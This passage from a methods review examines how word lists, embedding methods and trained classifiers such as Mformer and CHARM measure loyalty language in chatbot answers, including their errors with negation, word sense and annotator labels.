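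The other problem is specific to the eMFD, which scores every listed word on all five foundations. Many of its 3,270 words are ordinary news vocabulary with no strong link to any one foundation, and these pull each foundation's share towards one fifth. Suppose the sentence above appears in a longer answer with 27 other matched words, each scoring 0.10 on every foundation. The loyalty total rises from 0.74 to 3.44, the total for all foundations rises from 2.32 to 15.82, and the loyalty share falls from 32% to 22%.

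A difference of two percentage points in loyalty share can reflect different amounts of rewording, depending on the list. In a text with ten MFD matches, replacing one care word with a loyalty word moves the loyalty share by ten points. Under the eMFD, a two-point change in a long text may require a lot of rewording. This makes an average of share differences across the three lists hard to interpret. It is better to report each list separately, with the loyalty rate next to the share.

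### Using word vectors instead of exact matches

All three lists miss any loyalty word that isn't on them. Embedding methods try to solve this by representing each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program learns these vectors from a large collection of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

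Distributed dictionary representations (DDR) is the simplest of these methods. The researcher picks a short list of loyalty words, averages their vectors, averages the vectors of the words in the text, and takes the cosine between the two averages. The text gets a loyalty score even if none of its words is on the list, so an answer about standing by your mates can score highly. This is useful for short texts, but the score is harder to explain because every word in the text contributes a little to it.

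DDR also has trouble telling loyalty from betrayal. The two appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close together. In a toy example with two numbers per word, the first number represents group life in general and the second represents the side taken. The average loyalty vector is (0.9, 0.3) and the average betrayal vector is (0.9, −0.3). A text about standing by one's friends, at (0.8, 0.4), has a cosine of 0.99 with the loyalty vector. A text about betraying them, at (0.8, −0.4), still has a cosine of 0.71 with it, so DDR would rate both texts as close to loyalty.

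FrameAxis deals with this by subtracting one pole from the other, which removes what they have in common. In the example, the loyalty vector minus the betrayal vector is (0, 0.6), and the two texts have cosines of 0.45 and −0.45 with this axis. FrameAxis calculates two numbers for each text. "Bias" is the average position of its words on the axis, and "intensity" measures how far the words lie from the average position in the whole collection. A text with many strong words from both poles would have a bias near zero and a high intensity, whereas a weather report would have little bias or intensity. The virtue-minus-vice balance would be about the same for both.

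MoralStrength expands the MFD with related words and adds human ratings of each word from 1 (the vice) to 9 (the virtue), so a mild loyalty word counts less than a strong one. A newer method fits the axis to the eMFD so that each word's position is as close as possible to its crowd score. Its developers report that it matched crowd labels of tweets about COVID-19 at least as well as existing methods.

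*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* applies this kind of scoring to model output. Embedding methods improve coverage, but the basic versions ignore word order and give a word the same vector wherever it appears, so "He was loyal" and "He was not loyal" get nearly the same score.

### A list from another theory

The choice of theory also affects what a list counts as loyalty. According to morality as cooperation, a rival to moral foundations theory, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Family values and group loyalty are separate domains among its seven. In this account, people care for relatives because of shared genes, and stand by their groups because working together benefits every member. An answer about what cousins owe each other would count as loyalty under moral foundations theory but as family values under morality as cooperation.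 Zakharin and Bates make a similar distinction between loyalty to clan and loyalty to country.

Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a word list for this theory in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*. Like the eMFD, it is based on crowd annotations of text, collected on a platform called the Moral Narrative Analyzer. The new list did better than earlier ones, including the eMFD, in most of the ten analyses, which covered news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films.

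Two of the researchers had also worked on the eMFD, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. The result is still hard to apply to loyalty in chatbot answers. It covers the lists as a whole, so the new list could have performed better mainly because of domains other than loyalty, and none of the five kinds of text comes from a chatbot. The new list is most useful for telling whether a model's text appeals to family or to larger groups, since the older lists put both under one heading.

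### An early test on model output

Simmons used all three lists to test language models for "moral mimicry", meaning a change in moral vocabulary to suit a political identity. American conservatives emphasize the binding foundations more than liberals do, so a model that imitates this difference should use more loyalty words when a prompt asks for a conservative's reasoning than when it asks for a liberal's.

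The main experiment used 3,000 short scenarios, half of them morally acceptable and half not. Two thirds came from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives, and the rest from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Simmons left out the parts of Moral Stories that explain why an act is right or wrong, because they could have suggested moral vocabulary to the model. Each scenario appeared in four prompts, which asked for a liberal's or a conservative's moral arguments that the act was moral or immoral, for a total of 12,000 prompts.

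Simmons ran every prompt once through four models: one GPT-3 model (text-davinci-001), two GPT-3.5 models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and OPT-30B, an open model from Meta. Simmons turned off random sampling and cut each answer off at 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

To score the answers, Simmons merged the virtue and vice words, ignored the eMFD's sentiment scores, and calculated each foundation's share. The effect size for loyalty compares pairs of liberal and conservative answers that give the same verdict on the act in the same scenario. It is the loyalty share in the liberal answer minus the share in the conservative answer, averaged over all pairs. A negative number means the conservative answers used relatively more loyalty language, as expected. Pairing strengthens the design because the scenario affects both answers equally.

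With five foundations, four models and three lists, there were 60 average effects. Forty-nine went in the expected direction or showed no difference, and the other 11 went the opposite way, all by less than one percentage point. This is decent evidence that the models picked up political differences in moral vocabulary, but the 60 effects aren't independent, because the three lists scored the same answers and the foundations' shares must add up to 100%. If a liberal prompt produces more care and fairness words, the combined share of loyalty, authority and sanctity has to fall, even if the number of loyalty words stays the same.

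Loyalty was one of the less consistent foundations. Simmons repeated the comparison with five wordings of the prompt, and the results for loyalty depended on the list:

| List | Effect of the liberal identity on loyalty's share |
|---|---|
| MFD | Higher in all five wordings, the opposite of the prediction |
| MFD 2.0 | Lower in three of the five |
| eMFD | Lower or equal in all five |

The paper labels its first two results as the original MFD, which must be a mistake. Its later comparison with the eMFD suggests that the consistent reversal came from the original list, so the table attributes it to that list. For care and authority, every list and wording gave results in the expected direction.

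The reversal may come from the word list more than from the models. A similar reversal occurred in the sermons for which Graham and Haidt created the MFD. Ingroup words made up 0.52% of the liberal sermons and 0.22% of the conservative ones, mainly because liberal preachers more often used "group" and words that begin with "communit", "nation" and "individual". Raters who read the passages in context found that the conservative preachers supported group loyalty more. If a liberal prompt leads a model to write about individual rights and the community, the MFD will count both as loyalty language once the poles are merged. Simmons didn't test this explanation, but printing the matched words for each identity would be an easy way to check it.

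Wang and Inbar describe earlier research on human-written political texts, including party platforms and speeches in Congress, in which the link between ideology and moral language also depended on the dictionary. A loyalty result that holds under only one word list is weak evidence about the writer, whether human or model.

Simmons also checked whether the models used moral words where they fit. In a set of 1,300 actions from *Social Chemistry 101* whose human labels agreed, text-davinci-002 used relatively more loyalty language about loyalty actions than about the whole set, and the other four foundations showed the same pattern. So scores from the word lists vary with what a text is about, at least in clear cases. On 170 everyday situations for which several people had written moral rules, the model's mix of foundations was generally further from the human average than the typical person's.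 Some of that gap may arise because the people wrote one-sentence rules while the model wrote 50-word arguments.

A third experiment compared models of different sizes. Simmons added up the five effects for each model, counting each as positive if it went in the expected direction. The total tended to rise with size among the OPT models tested, which ranged from 350 million to 30 billion parameters (a correlation of .69), but only weakly among the GPT-3 models (.23). Neither correlation is precise, because one family had five models and the other had four. The three larger GPT-3 models showed the expected effect for care, fairness, authority and sanctity, but again not for loyalty.

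All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and they completed text more than they answered questions. Current chatbots write much longer answers and may respond differently to an instruction to argue as a conservative, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to them. The paired prompts are still worth copying. A repeat on current models should allow full-length answers and count loyalty and betrayal words separately. It should also report the loyalty rate for each word list and the ten or twenty words that contribute most to the difference between the two identities.

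## How negation, word sense and context mislead word counts

A word list counts a listed word wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the sentence means. The table shows seven sentences a chatbot might write and the loyalty or betrayal count each would get from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which includes "family" and every word that begins with "loyal", "betray", "traitor" or "individual".

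| Sentence | Count | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| "She would never betray them." | 1 betrayal | Describes a loyal person |
| "Sign up for the shop's loyalty programme." | 1 loyalty | Not about loyalty |
| "Sine and cosine belong to the same family of functions." | 1 loyalty | Not about loyalty |
| "It depends on the individuals involved." | 1 betrayal | Not about loyalty |
| "Loyalty is no excuse for hiding a theft." | 1 loyalty | Raises loyalty and rejects it |
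| "You asked whether reporting him would make you a traitor." | 1 betrayal | Restates the user's question |
| "He kept quiet because she was his sister." | 0 | Describes a loyal act |

### Negation

"She would never betray them" mentions betrayal, so a study of mentions should keep the match. The match becomes misleading when a researcher subtracts betrayal words from loyalty words and takes the negative balance as a sign of disloyalty. Negation also misleads counts of emotion words. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a literature review, gives the example "This is not good", which the word-counting program LIWC scores as positive emotion. The software for the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) removes very common words before scoring. Lists of such words usually include "not", so the software may remove the negation too.

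Counting a negated betrayal word as a loyalty word corrects the error in some sentences but not others. Chatbots often reassure people with lines such as "Reporting him is not a betrayal", which means that someone can report a friend without being disloyal. This method would wrongly count that line as support for standing by the friend.

The other words in a text may not show whether it is about loyalty or betrayal either. For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, with loyalty and betrayal as separate labels. Tweets about loyalty and tweets about betrayal tended to share vocabulary.

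### Word sense and topic

"Loyalty programme" and "family of functions" use listed words in non-moral senses. Stems also cause unintended matches. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) found that LIWC counts "faithless" as a positive word, presumably because it begins with "faith". A loyalty list with that stem would count "faithless" as loyalty, although it describes betrayal.

Other matched words have the intended sense but make no moral appeal. "Talk to your family about the money" and "family comes first" both refer to relatives, but only the second is about loyalty. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* found that Reddit posts containing "mother" scored higher on MFD loyalty than posts containing "father". People who write about their mothers seem unlikely to care more about loyalty, so the difference probably reflects the words that come up in posts about mothers.

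Moral words often appear without a moral argument. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected German passages that each contained at least one word from a list of 3,000, and two annotators decided whether each passage used a moral value to support a demand. Only 18% did in the parts of the collection meant for training and tuning. That figure is probably too low, because the share was 45% in the test portion, where experts reread the passages first labelled neutral. Many of the passages without a moral argument were descriptive, such as a report that researchers had collected data on child poverty. A descriptive passage can still mention a moral concern, but a word count can't distinguish it from an argument.

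Even a word used in its moral sense can mean different things to different writers. Kraft and Klemmensen, in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that liberal and conservative American politicians use the same moral terms with different meanings. Two chatbot answers could likewise use "loyalty" equally often, one to mean keeping a friend's secret and the other to mean obeying an employer.

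### Loyalty rejected, restated or left unnamed

In "Loyalty is no excuse for hiding a theft", it is correct to count the word "loyalty" as a mention of the value but wrong to count it as an endorsement. Changing the dictionary's word list won't help, because the rejection is in the phrase "no excuse for", which could apply to any value.

In the sentence about the traitor, the betrayal word comes from the user. Similarly, if a character in a story shouts "Traitor!", the word expresses the character's judgment, which the story may later show to be unfair.

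Word counts can also miss loyalty when a sentence expresses it without a listed word, as in "He kept quiet because she was his sister." Researchers can find such cases by having annotators highlight the words or phrases that justify each label, as *MFTCXplain* did. Any loyalty highlight that contains no listed word is one the list would miss.

Longer answers are more likely to contain a stray match. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* describes a 140-word post that counted as being about authority because it contained "refuse" once. Across the posts, the number of matched words correlated with length at .59 for the MFD, .72 for MFD 2.0 and .98 for the eMFD. A raw eMFD match count therefore mostly measures length. Dividing by length removed the strong correlations, but stray matches are still errors.

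### How common the errors are

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured these errors for emotion words. Three judges read 1,000 Facebook posts, each containing a word from LIWC's positive or negative emotion list, and decided whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence. It did in 70.4% of cases. The judges were lenient and accepted "Happy New Year" as positive emotion, so a stricter standard would have given a lower figure. Precision also depends heavily on the text. In an earlier study they cite, of an online breast cancer support group, only 31% of matches were correct.

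One annotator then sorted 100 of the wrong matches by cause.

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong word sense | 38 |
| Negation, as in "Don't be afraid to fail" | 16 |
| Wrong part of speech, such as "play" as a noun | 15 |
| The writer wants the emotion but doesn't have it | 6 |
| A stem matches an unrelated word, as "numb" matches "number" | 5 |
| Other, including sarcasm and memes | 24 |

The published numbers add up to 104, perhaps because a few matches received two labels. If the same proportions held for all the wrong matches, removing every negated match would raise precision from 70% to about 74%. Removing every match with the wrong sense or part of speech would raise it to about 83%. In these posts, negation caused fewer wrong matches than ambiguous words did, even though it is the best-known weakness of word counts.

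The proportions could differ for loyalty in chatbot answers. Advice contains a lot of reassurance such as "you're not betraying him", which would make negation more common. The figures also leave out loyalty expressed without any of the listed words.

### Which errors cancel between models

When comparing two models, errors matter less if they affect both models equally. For example, if both use "family" descriptively at the same rate, the false matches add the same amount to both scores and cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Errors that come from one model's writing habits remain in the difference.

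Suppose two models each write 100 answers of 150 words, or 15,000 words per model.

| Matches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine loyalty and betrayal words | 60 | 45 |
| "Family" used descriptively | 30 | 30 |
| "Individual" or "individuals" | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 105 | 135 |
| Rate per 100 words | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model A uses more loyalty language than Model B, with 0.40 genuine matches per 100 words against 0.30. The word list ranks Model B higher because Model B often uses the word "individuals", which is on the list. Without that entry, the rates are 0.60 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B, and each still includes 0.20 false matches. These cancel when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other, so the difference of 0.10 is correct. They don't cancel when the researcher divides the rates, so Model A appears to use 20% more loyalty language when it actually uses 33% more.

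A model's word habits can also distort the balance between loyalty and betrayal counts. "Individuals" counts as betrayal and "community" as loyalty, so a model that tends to write "individuals" looks less loyal than one that tends to write "community", even if both give the same advice. Collecting more answers only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong result, because the habit appears in the new answers too.

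If a word list misses the same share of loyalty passages for two models, it understates the difference between them but keeps their order. Suppose 80 of Model A's passages express loyalty and 60 of Model B's do. A list that finds half of each gives counts of 40 and 30, a gap of 10 instead of 20. If Model B's passages name loyalty more openly, the list might find 80% of them while still finding half of Model A's. The counts would then be 40 and 48, which wrongly puts Model B ahead.

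A paired design, in which one model answers two versions of a prompt, removes most of the effect of the model's habitual word choices. The effect returns if one version changes those choices, for example by asking for a formal tone that makes the model use "individuals" more often.

### A benchmark that relies on the eMFD

Researchers also use word lists to choose the texts for a test, which builds the lists' errors into the test. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* used word lists to choose the texts for MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short scenarios that test whether irrelevant details change the moral features a model identifies.

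The researchers gave the eMFD to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, and asked it for themes that exemplify each foundation. The model's loyalty themes include "loyal" and "patriotism", but also "awarded", "friendly" and "outstanding", which suggest praise or warmth more than loyalty. "Awarded" and "outstanding" also appear under fairness. "Solidarity" appears under care, fairness and loyalty, "loyalty" also appears under authority, and "betrayal" also appears under harm. This overlap is unsurprising because a word could enter the main lists with a probability of only 0.15 for a foundation. At that threshold, annotators looking for loyalty left the word unhighlighted in 85% of its appearances.

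Another model, GPT-5.4, wrote 4,532 scenarios based on the themes, and the researchers filtered them using eMFD scores. To pass, a scenario needed a ratio of moral to non-moral words of at least 1, and its intended foundation had to score above the average for all the foundations. The filter rejected 318 scenarios, or 7%. From the rest, the researchers selected 1,000 spread almost evenly across combinations of foundations and social settings, prioritizing those with the highest scores for the intended foundation.

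This filter guarantees only that a loyalty scenario contains certain vocabulary, not that the scenario is mainly about loyalty, or about it at all. If a scenario scored 0.14 for care, 0.12 for loyalty, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09 for the other foundations, the average would be 0.11, and it would pass as a loyalty scenario although care scored higher. The low rejection rate is also weak evidence of quality, because the themes and the filter came from the same dictionary. A scenario about someone "awarded" a prize for "outstanding" work has a good chance of passing whether or not it involves loyalty. The preference for high scores probably also works against scenarios that express loyalty indirectly, like the one about the quiet brother.

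The researchers used the eMFD again when they added irrelevant details, accepting a new version only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words fell. A detail with few words from the dictionary can lower the ratio and still matter morally. For example, "She had brought him up alone" might pass even though it changes what he owes her. Two experts also checked 30 of the altered scenarios and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant, but their check doesn't support the foundation labels.

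The study's main result depends little on those labels, because it compares each model's answers to the original and altered versions of the same scenario. A mislabelled scenario still tests whether the answers stay the same. The labels matter much more for the claim that the benchmark covers all the foundations, and for anyone reusing its loyalty scenarios as examples of loyalty.

### What the repairs fix and break

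The simplest repair is to drop ambiguous entries. Schwartz and colleagues automated this by using hand-labelled text to estimate how often each word appears as its most common part of speech with its most common meaning, then removing words that often appear as something else. The shorter lists had higher precision on the Facebook posts but lower recall. They considered that a reasonable trade-off for someone with millions of posts, but a study of 800 chatbot answers has far fewer matches to lose. The method might also keep "individual", because its meaning is fairly stable even though it isn't betrayal.

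A researcher can remove such words by hand, but the right choices depend on the text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a pruned list to estimate the stance of models' moral explanations, and warns that its exclusions may not suit other subjects. Dropping "family", for example, would make counts more accurate for maths lessons but less accurate for advice about relatives. Wang and Inbar point out that counts of uncommon words depend heavily on exactly which words are listed. The researcher should therefore choose the exclusions before comparing models, and report the results with and without them.

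A sense filter keeps the dictionary entry and removes only the unwanted uses. Simple rules can exclude "loyalty" before "card", "points" or "programme", and software can try to work out the meaning of other words from their context. People can do this more carefully. *Morality Codebook*, a guide to coding song lyrics, tells coders to use the surrounding words to understand the keyword, and to choose no foundation if the word could fit most of them. A sense filter can't separate "talk to your family" from "family comes first", because "family" means the same thing in both. It also doesn't add missing word forms, such as "deified", which MFD 2.0 leaves out even though it includes "deify".

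Programs usually handle negation by checking a window of a few words before each match and marking the match as negated if the window contains "not", "never" or a similar word. A three-word window handles "She would never betray them" and "I don't think he betrayed anyone". It misses "There is no evidence at all that he betrayed you" because "no" is too far away, and "She refused to betray them" because the sentence has no negation word. It also wrongly marks "loyal" as negated in "He was not only loyal but brave". A wider window catches more distant negations but also marks more matches that the negation doesn't apply to.

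A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, can connect a negation to the words it applies to even when they are far apart. It needs extra rules for "not only" and for verbs such as "refuse" and "avoid", and it will misread some sentences. The eMFD software can also use a parser to identify who performs an action and who receives it, which helps distinguish "He betrayed his sister" from "His sister betrayed him". But even perfect parsing would not show that "Reporting him is not a betrayal" favors reporting. Counting negated matches in a separate column is safer than deleting them or switching them between loyalty and betrayal.

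To avoid counting words from restated questions, a program can ignore any dictionary word that also appears in the prompt. This excludes "traitor" from "You asked whether reporting him would make you a traitor", but also from a later sentence such as "Only a traitor would report him", where the model is making its own claim. Removing only the sentences that closely repeat the prompt discards fewer of the model's own claims. Ignoring everything in quotation marks also discards relevant text in stories, where the dialogue may contain most of the moral argument.

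None of these repairs detects loyalty in text that contains no word on the list. Adding "sister" would catch the example of the man who kept quiet, but it would also count mentions of sisters that have nothing to do with loyalty. A trained classifier may be able to tell these cases apart because it uses the whole sentence.

### Testing a list with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature. It shows whether a tool responds to or ignores that feature as it should.

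| Feature | Pair | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "She would betray them." / "She would never betray them." | Both mention betrayal, but only the first describes disloyalty |
| Word sense | "He asked about her loyalty." / "He asked about her loyalty card." | Only the first mentions loyalty |
| Writing habit | "It depends on the people involved." / "It depends on the individuals involved." | Neither mentions loyalty |
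| Stance | "Loyalty is a good reason to keep quiet." / "Loyalty is a poor reason to keep quiet." | Both mention loyalty, but only the first endorses it |
| Restatement | "Reporting him would make you a traitor." / "You asked if reporting him would make you a traitor." | Only the first is the model's own claim |
| No listed word | "He kept quiet because she was asleep." / "He kept quiet because she was his sister." | Only the second is about loyalty |

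A pair should count as correct only if the tool gets both sentences right. By that standard, the plain MFD gets all six pairs wrong. In the pairs for word sense, writing habit and missing words, it gets one of the two sentences right, so scoring the sentences separately would give it 50% on those pairs.

A practical test set has about 20 pairs of sentences per feature. The best source is real answers from the models under study, edited as little as possible. Two people should label the sentences without seeing the tool's output, and the researcher should drop any pair on which they disagree. The set also needs pairs that a change to the rules might break, such as "He was loyal" and "He was not only loyal but brave", which should both get the same result. The researcher should hold back half of the pairs until the end, because repeatedly adjusting the rules to fit the same sentences will inflate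 the score.

The following results are invented to show how to read such a test. Each row has 20 pairs.

| Type of pair | Plain list | Three-word window | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby negation | 0 | 18 | 17 |
| Distant negation | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| "Not only" and similar phrases | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Word sense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The window gets 21 more negation pairs right but introduces errors in 14 of the "not only" pairs. The test contains equal numbers of constructions that are not equally common in real answers, so its totals are much less useful than the separate rows. Suppose a sample of 200 matches contains 20 nearby negations, two distant ones and one "not only". At the rates in the table, the window would correct about 18 matches and introduce about one error, which makes it well worth using. Each row is also imprecise because it has only 20 pairs. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible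 with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Researchers need ordinary text labelled by people to find out how common each construction is. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues created such a set from German political manifestos in *Moral reckoning* (2025) to test moral dictionaries against human judgement. Manifestos contain little reassurance and few restated questions, so a study of chatbots needs its own sample of chatbot answers.

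## Scoring loyalty with trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which texts people see as about loyalty. It uses the whole text instead of a fixed set of words, so it may recognise "He kept quiet because she was his sister", which a word list misses. Its mistakes are harder to inspect, though, because it doesn't produce a list of matched words. Those mistakes also depend on which texts the classifier learned from and who labelled them.

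### From labelled texts to a yes or no

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* describes each step in building Mformer, a publicly available set of five classifiers. Its developers combined 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had already labelled. For loyalty, the label is 1 if the text expresses the foundation and 0 if it doesn't. The developers set aside a tenth of the texts for testing and trained the classifiers on the rest.

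The next step turns each text into numbers. A program splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and adds a marker at the start. An encoder then gives every token a vector that depends on the tokens around it, so "loyalty" gets a different vector in "loyalty card" than in "loyalty to his friends". BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used encoders, learned to do this by predicting hidden words in large collections of text. Mformer uses the smaller version of RoBERTa, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and uses the start marker's vector as a summary of the whole text.

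A small extra network turns this summary into two numbers, a for "loyalty" and b for "not loyalty", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If a is 1.2 and b is −0.2, the score is 0.80. Each foundation has its own yes-or-no output, so a text can score highly for both loyalty and care. Mformer has a separate copy of RoBERTa for each foundation. A single copy with five outputs needs much less storage, but its AUC was 10.7% to 19.3% lower.

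Before training, the extra network gives meaningless scores. Training improves them by reducing the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the human label. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p is the score. For a text people labelled as loyalty, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program takes a small batch of texts (16 for Mformer), works out how each value in the network affects the loss, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. It goes through the whole training set several times. Too few passes leave the classifier inaccurate, and too many can make it memorise the training texts, so Mformer's developers tried between two and six passes and kept the number that worked best on texts held back from training.

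The researcher then chooses a threshold. If it is 0.5, a text that scores 0.80 counts as loyalty and one that scores 0.45 doesn't.

### The labelled corpora

Mformer's training texts come from three corpora of human-written English.

| Corpus | Texts | Average length | Share labelled loyalty | What annotators looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 34,987 tweets | 19 tokens | 31.1% | Putting one's group first, or betraying or abandoning it |
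| News | 34,262 sentences | 28 tokens | 24.4% | Group pride, patriotism and sacrifice, or putting oneself first and damaging the group's image |
| Reddit | 17,886 comments | 42 tokens | 11.1% | Cooperation within the group and competition with outsiders, or abandonment, cheating and treason |

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues released in 2020, covers seven topics, including the 2016 US presidential election, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet, marking loyalty and betrayal separately. The news sentences come from articles that annotators highlighted for the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD). Mformer's developers split these articles into sentences and labelled a sentence as loyalty if any part of it was highlighted for loyalty.

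Trager and colleagues report 16,123 comments in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, but the public release contains more. Their annotators were undergraduate research assistants with two months of training, and the five best performers did most of the annotation. To find enough moral content, the researchers scored each comment by how close its word vectors were to those of moral seed words, then drew half of the sample from the highest-scoring 5%. The corpus therefore probably underrepresents comments that express loyalty in ordinary words.

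The shares in the table are high partly because Mformer's developers counted a text as loyalty if at least one annotator did. By majority vote, only 3.7% of the Reddit comments are about loyalty, about a third of the share in the table. The developers argue that annotators are more likely to miss a moral concern than to imagine one, and that a majority rule would leave too few examples. But their rule also lets through any single annotator's mistakes. If each of three annotators independently applied the label to 5% of unrelated comments, about 14% of those comments would count as loyalty. Because of this rule, a high score from Mformer predicts that at least one annotator would see loyalty in the text, not that most would.

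Mformer's developers consider the three definitions consistent enough to combine, but they conflict in places. The annotation instructions for the news articles list "unity" and "solidarity" as key concepts of fairness, whereas the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) lists "solidarity" under loyalty. One of the news sentences with the highest loyalty scores is about a rally "offering unity and solidarity for all", so the classifier evidently associates these words with loyalty, even though the news annotators were told to treat them as fairness.

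Annotators agree only moderately about moral foundations. Trager and colleagues wanted annotators to report their own reading of a comment instead of relying on stereotypes, so they didn't try to maximize agreement. Their annotators leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American, which could affect what they recognized as loyalty.

High agreement can make annotations of a rare label look more reliable than they are. In a later validation for *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) had three people label 100 tweets about COVID-19. The annotators agreed on 89% of their loyalty decisions and 85% of their betrayal decisions, but the kappas, which correct for chance, were only 0.35 and 0.19. A majority saw loyalty in only five tweets and betrayal in six, so most of the agreement was about tweets that expressed neither. A classifier trained on labels like these will also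 learn some of the annotators' inconsistency.

### Mformer, MoralBERT and CHARM

Mformer gives loyalty and betrayal one joint score. Its developers merged the two because cultures differ in what they consider a virtue, because labelling text as virtue or vice adds another source of error, and because not every corpus has those labels. The score therefore shows only that a text is about loyalty or betrayal, not which of the two.

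MoralBERT, a classifier based on BERT, has ten outputs, including one for loyalty and one for betrayal. It was trained on the Twitter corpus, which labels the two separately. Separate outputs help a researcher who wants to know whether a text such as "He has betrayed everyone who works there with you" mentions betrayal, but they don't show whether the text endorses loyalty.

CHARM, Fu and Rizoiu's classifier, also has ten outputs but starts from a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They left the original model unchanged and trained additional parameters equal to 0.56% of its size. In the first stage, CHARM learned a single label for each foundation, covering both virtue and vice, from 30% of Mformer's training texts and from *MFTCXplain*, the multilingual set of tweets in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. In the second stage, it learned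 to separate virtue from vice using only *MFTCXplain*. About 490 of that set's 3,245 tweets are labeled for loyalty and about 440 for betrayal. These tweets are in four languages and mostly come from discussions that involve hate speech, so CHARM learned to distinguish loyalty from betrayal using a narrow set of examples.

The second stage adds three kinds of information:

- The highlighted words. CHARM learns to predict which words a person would highlight and gives them more weight when it summarizes the text.
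- Scores from the word list for morality as cooperation, which separates family values from group loyalty.
- A predicted probability that the text is hate speech.

The highlights seem to help with at least one kind of mistake. In a passage about teamwork and "everyone pitching in", CHARM detected loyalty, while a version trained without highlights detected authority instead. Fu and Rizoiu chose their examples from texts that CHARM labelled correctly and the other version didn't, so the passage doesn't show how often the highlights fix this mistake.

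The evidence for the word-list scores is mixed. Without them, CHARM's average F1 across the five foundations stayed the same on *MFTCXplain* and fell on the other seven test sets in the comparison. Its average AUC also fell on most sets but rose slightly on two collections of moral rules, from 0.77 to 0.79 and from 0.73 to 0.75. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, the lower F1 on those two sets may reflect poorly placed thresholds more than worse ranking of texts. The scores also reintroduce errors from the word lists, and Fu and Rizoiu acknowledge that the scores may add noise.

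### Results for loyalty

Studies often report averages over all foundations, which can hide a poor result for loyalty. The table gives results for loyalty and betrayal only. Figures are comparable only if they come from the same test set.

| Classifier | Test set | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word weights | Held-out tweets, news and Reddit comments | Loyalty AUC | 0.76 |
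| Logistic regression on sentence vectors | Held-out tweets, news and Reddit comments | Loyalty AUC | 0.77 |
| Mformer | Held-out tweets, news and Reddit comments | Loyalty AUC | 0.83 |
| Mformer | Held-out news sentences only | Loyalty AUC | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression on sentence vectors | 115 moral vignettes | Loyalty AUC | 0.76 |
| Mformer | 115 moral vignettes | Loyalty AUC | 0.75 |
| Mformer | 29,239 rules from *Social Chemistry 101* | Loyalty AUC | 0.80 |
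| CHARM | 100 tweets about COVID-19 | Loyalty AUC | 0.87 |
| CHARM | 100 tweets about COVID-19 | Betrayal AUC | 0.71 |

On the mixed test set, the three moral dictionaries have loyalty AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.60. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here weights individual words and ignores their order, reaches 0.76. Most of Mformer's advantage over the dictionaries therefore seems to come from learning word weights from labelled texts, and a smaller part from using context. A researcher with labelled texts but no suitable hardware would lose fairly little by using the simpler model.

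Using context appears to remove at least one word-list error. The MFD gave Reddit posts containing "mother" higher loyalty scores than posts containing "father", but Mformer's average scores for the two groups did not differ significantly.

Mformer performed worst on news sentences, and among those, loyalty was the hardest foundation to detect. Its developers suspect the labels are the cause. Annotators highlighted passages while reading whole articles, so a sentence may have a loyalty label because of something in the surrounding paragraph.

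The vignettes are a better test of unfamiliar text because Clifford and colleagues checked that most readers picked the intended foundation. Mformer's AUC was 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty. Logistic regression reached 0.76 for loyalty, but a difference of 0.01 is meaningless with only 16 loyalty vignettes. Moving one of them from the lowest rank to the highest would raise the AUC by about 0.06.

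Mformer tended to misclassify some of the loyalty vignettes as authority, including one about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team at a homecoming game. The way Clifford and colleagues wrote the vignettes may contribute to these errors. They found that a disloyal act works best when the actor represents the group, and such a person often holds a position in it, such as mayor, ambassador or head cheerleader. Mformer could make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer about a manager who lets down her team.

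CHARM's loyalty and betrayal results are much less certain than they appear from the AUCs, because they depend on five loyalty tweets and six betrayal tweets. For betrayal, CHARM's average precision, which summarizes how many of the top-ranked texts are correct, was only 0.14. Fu and Rizoiu warn against drawing strong conclusions about the rare labels.

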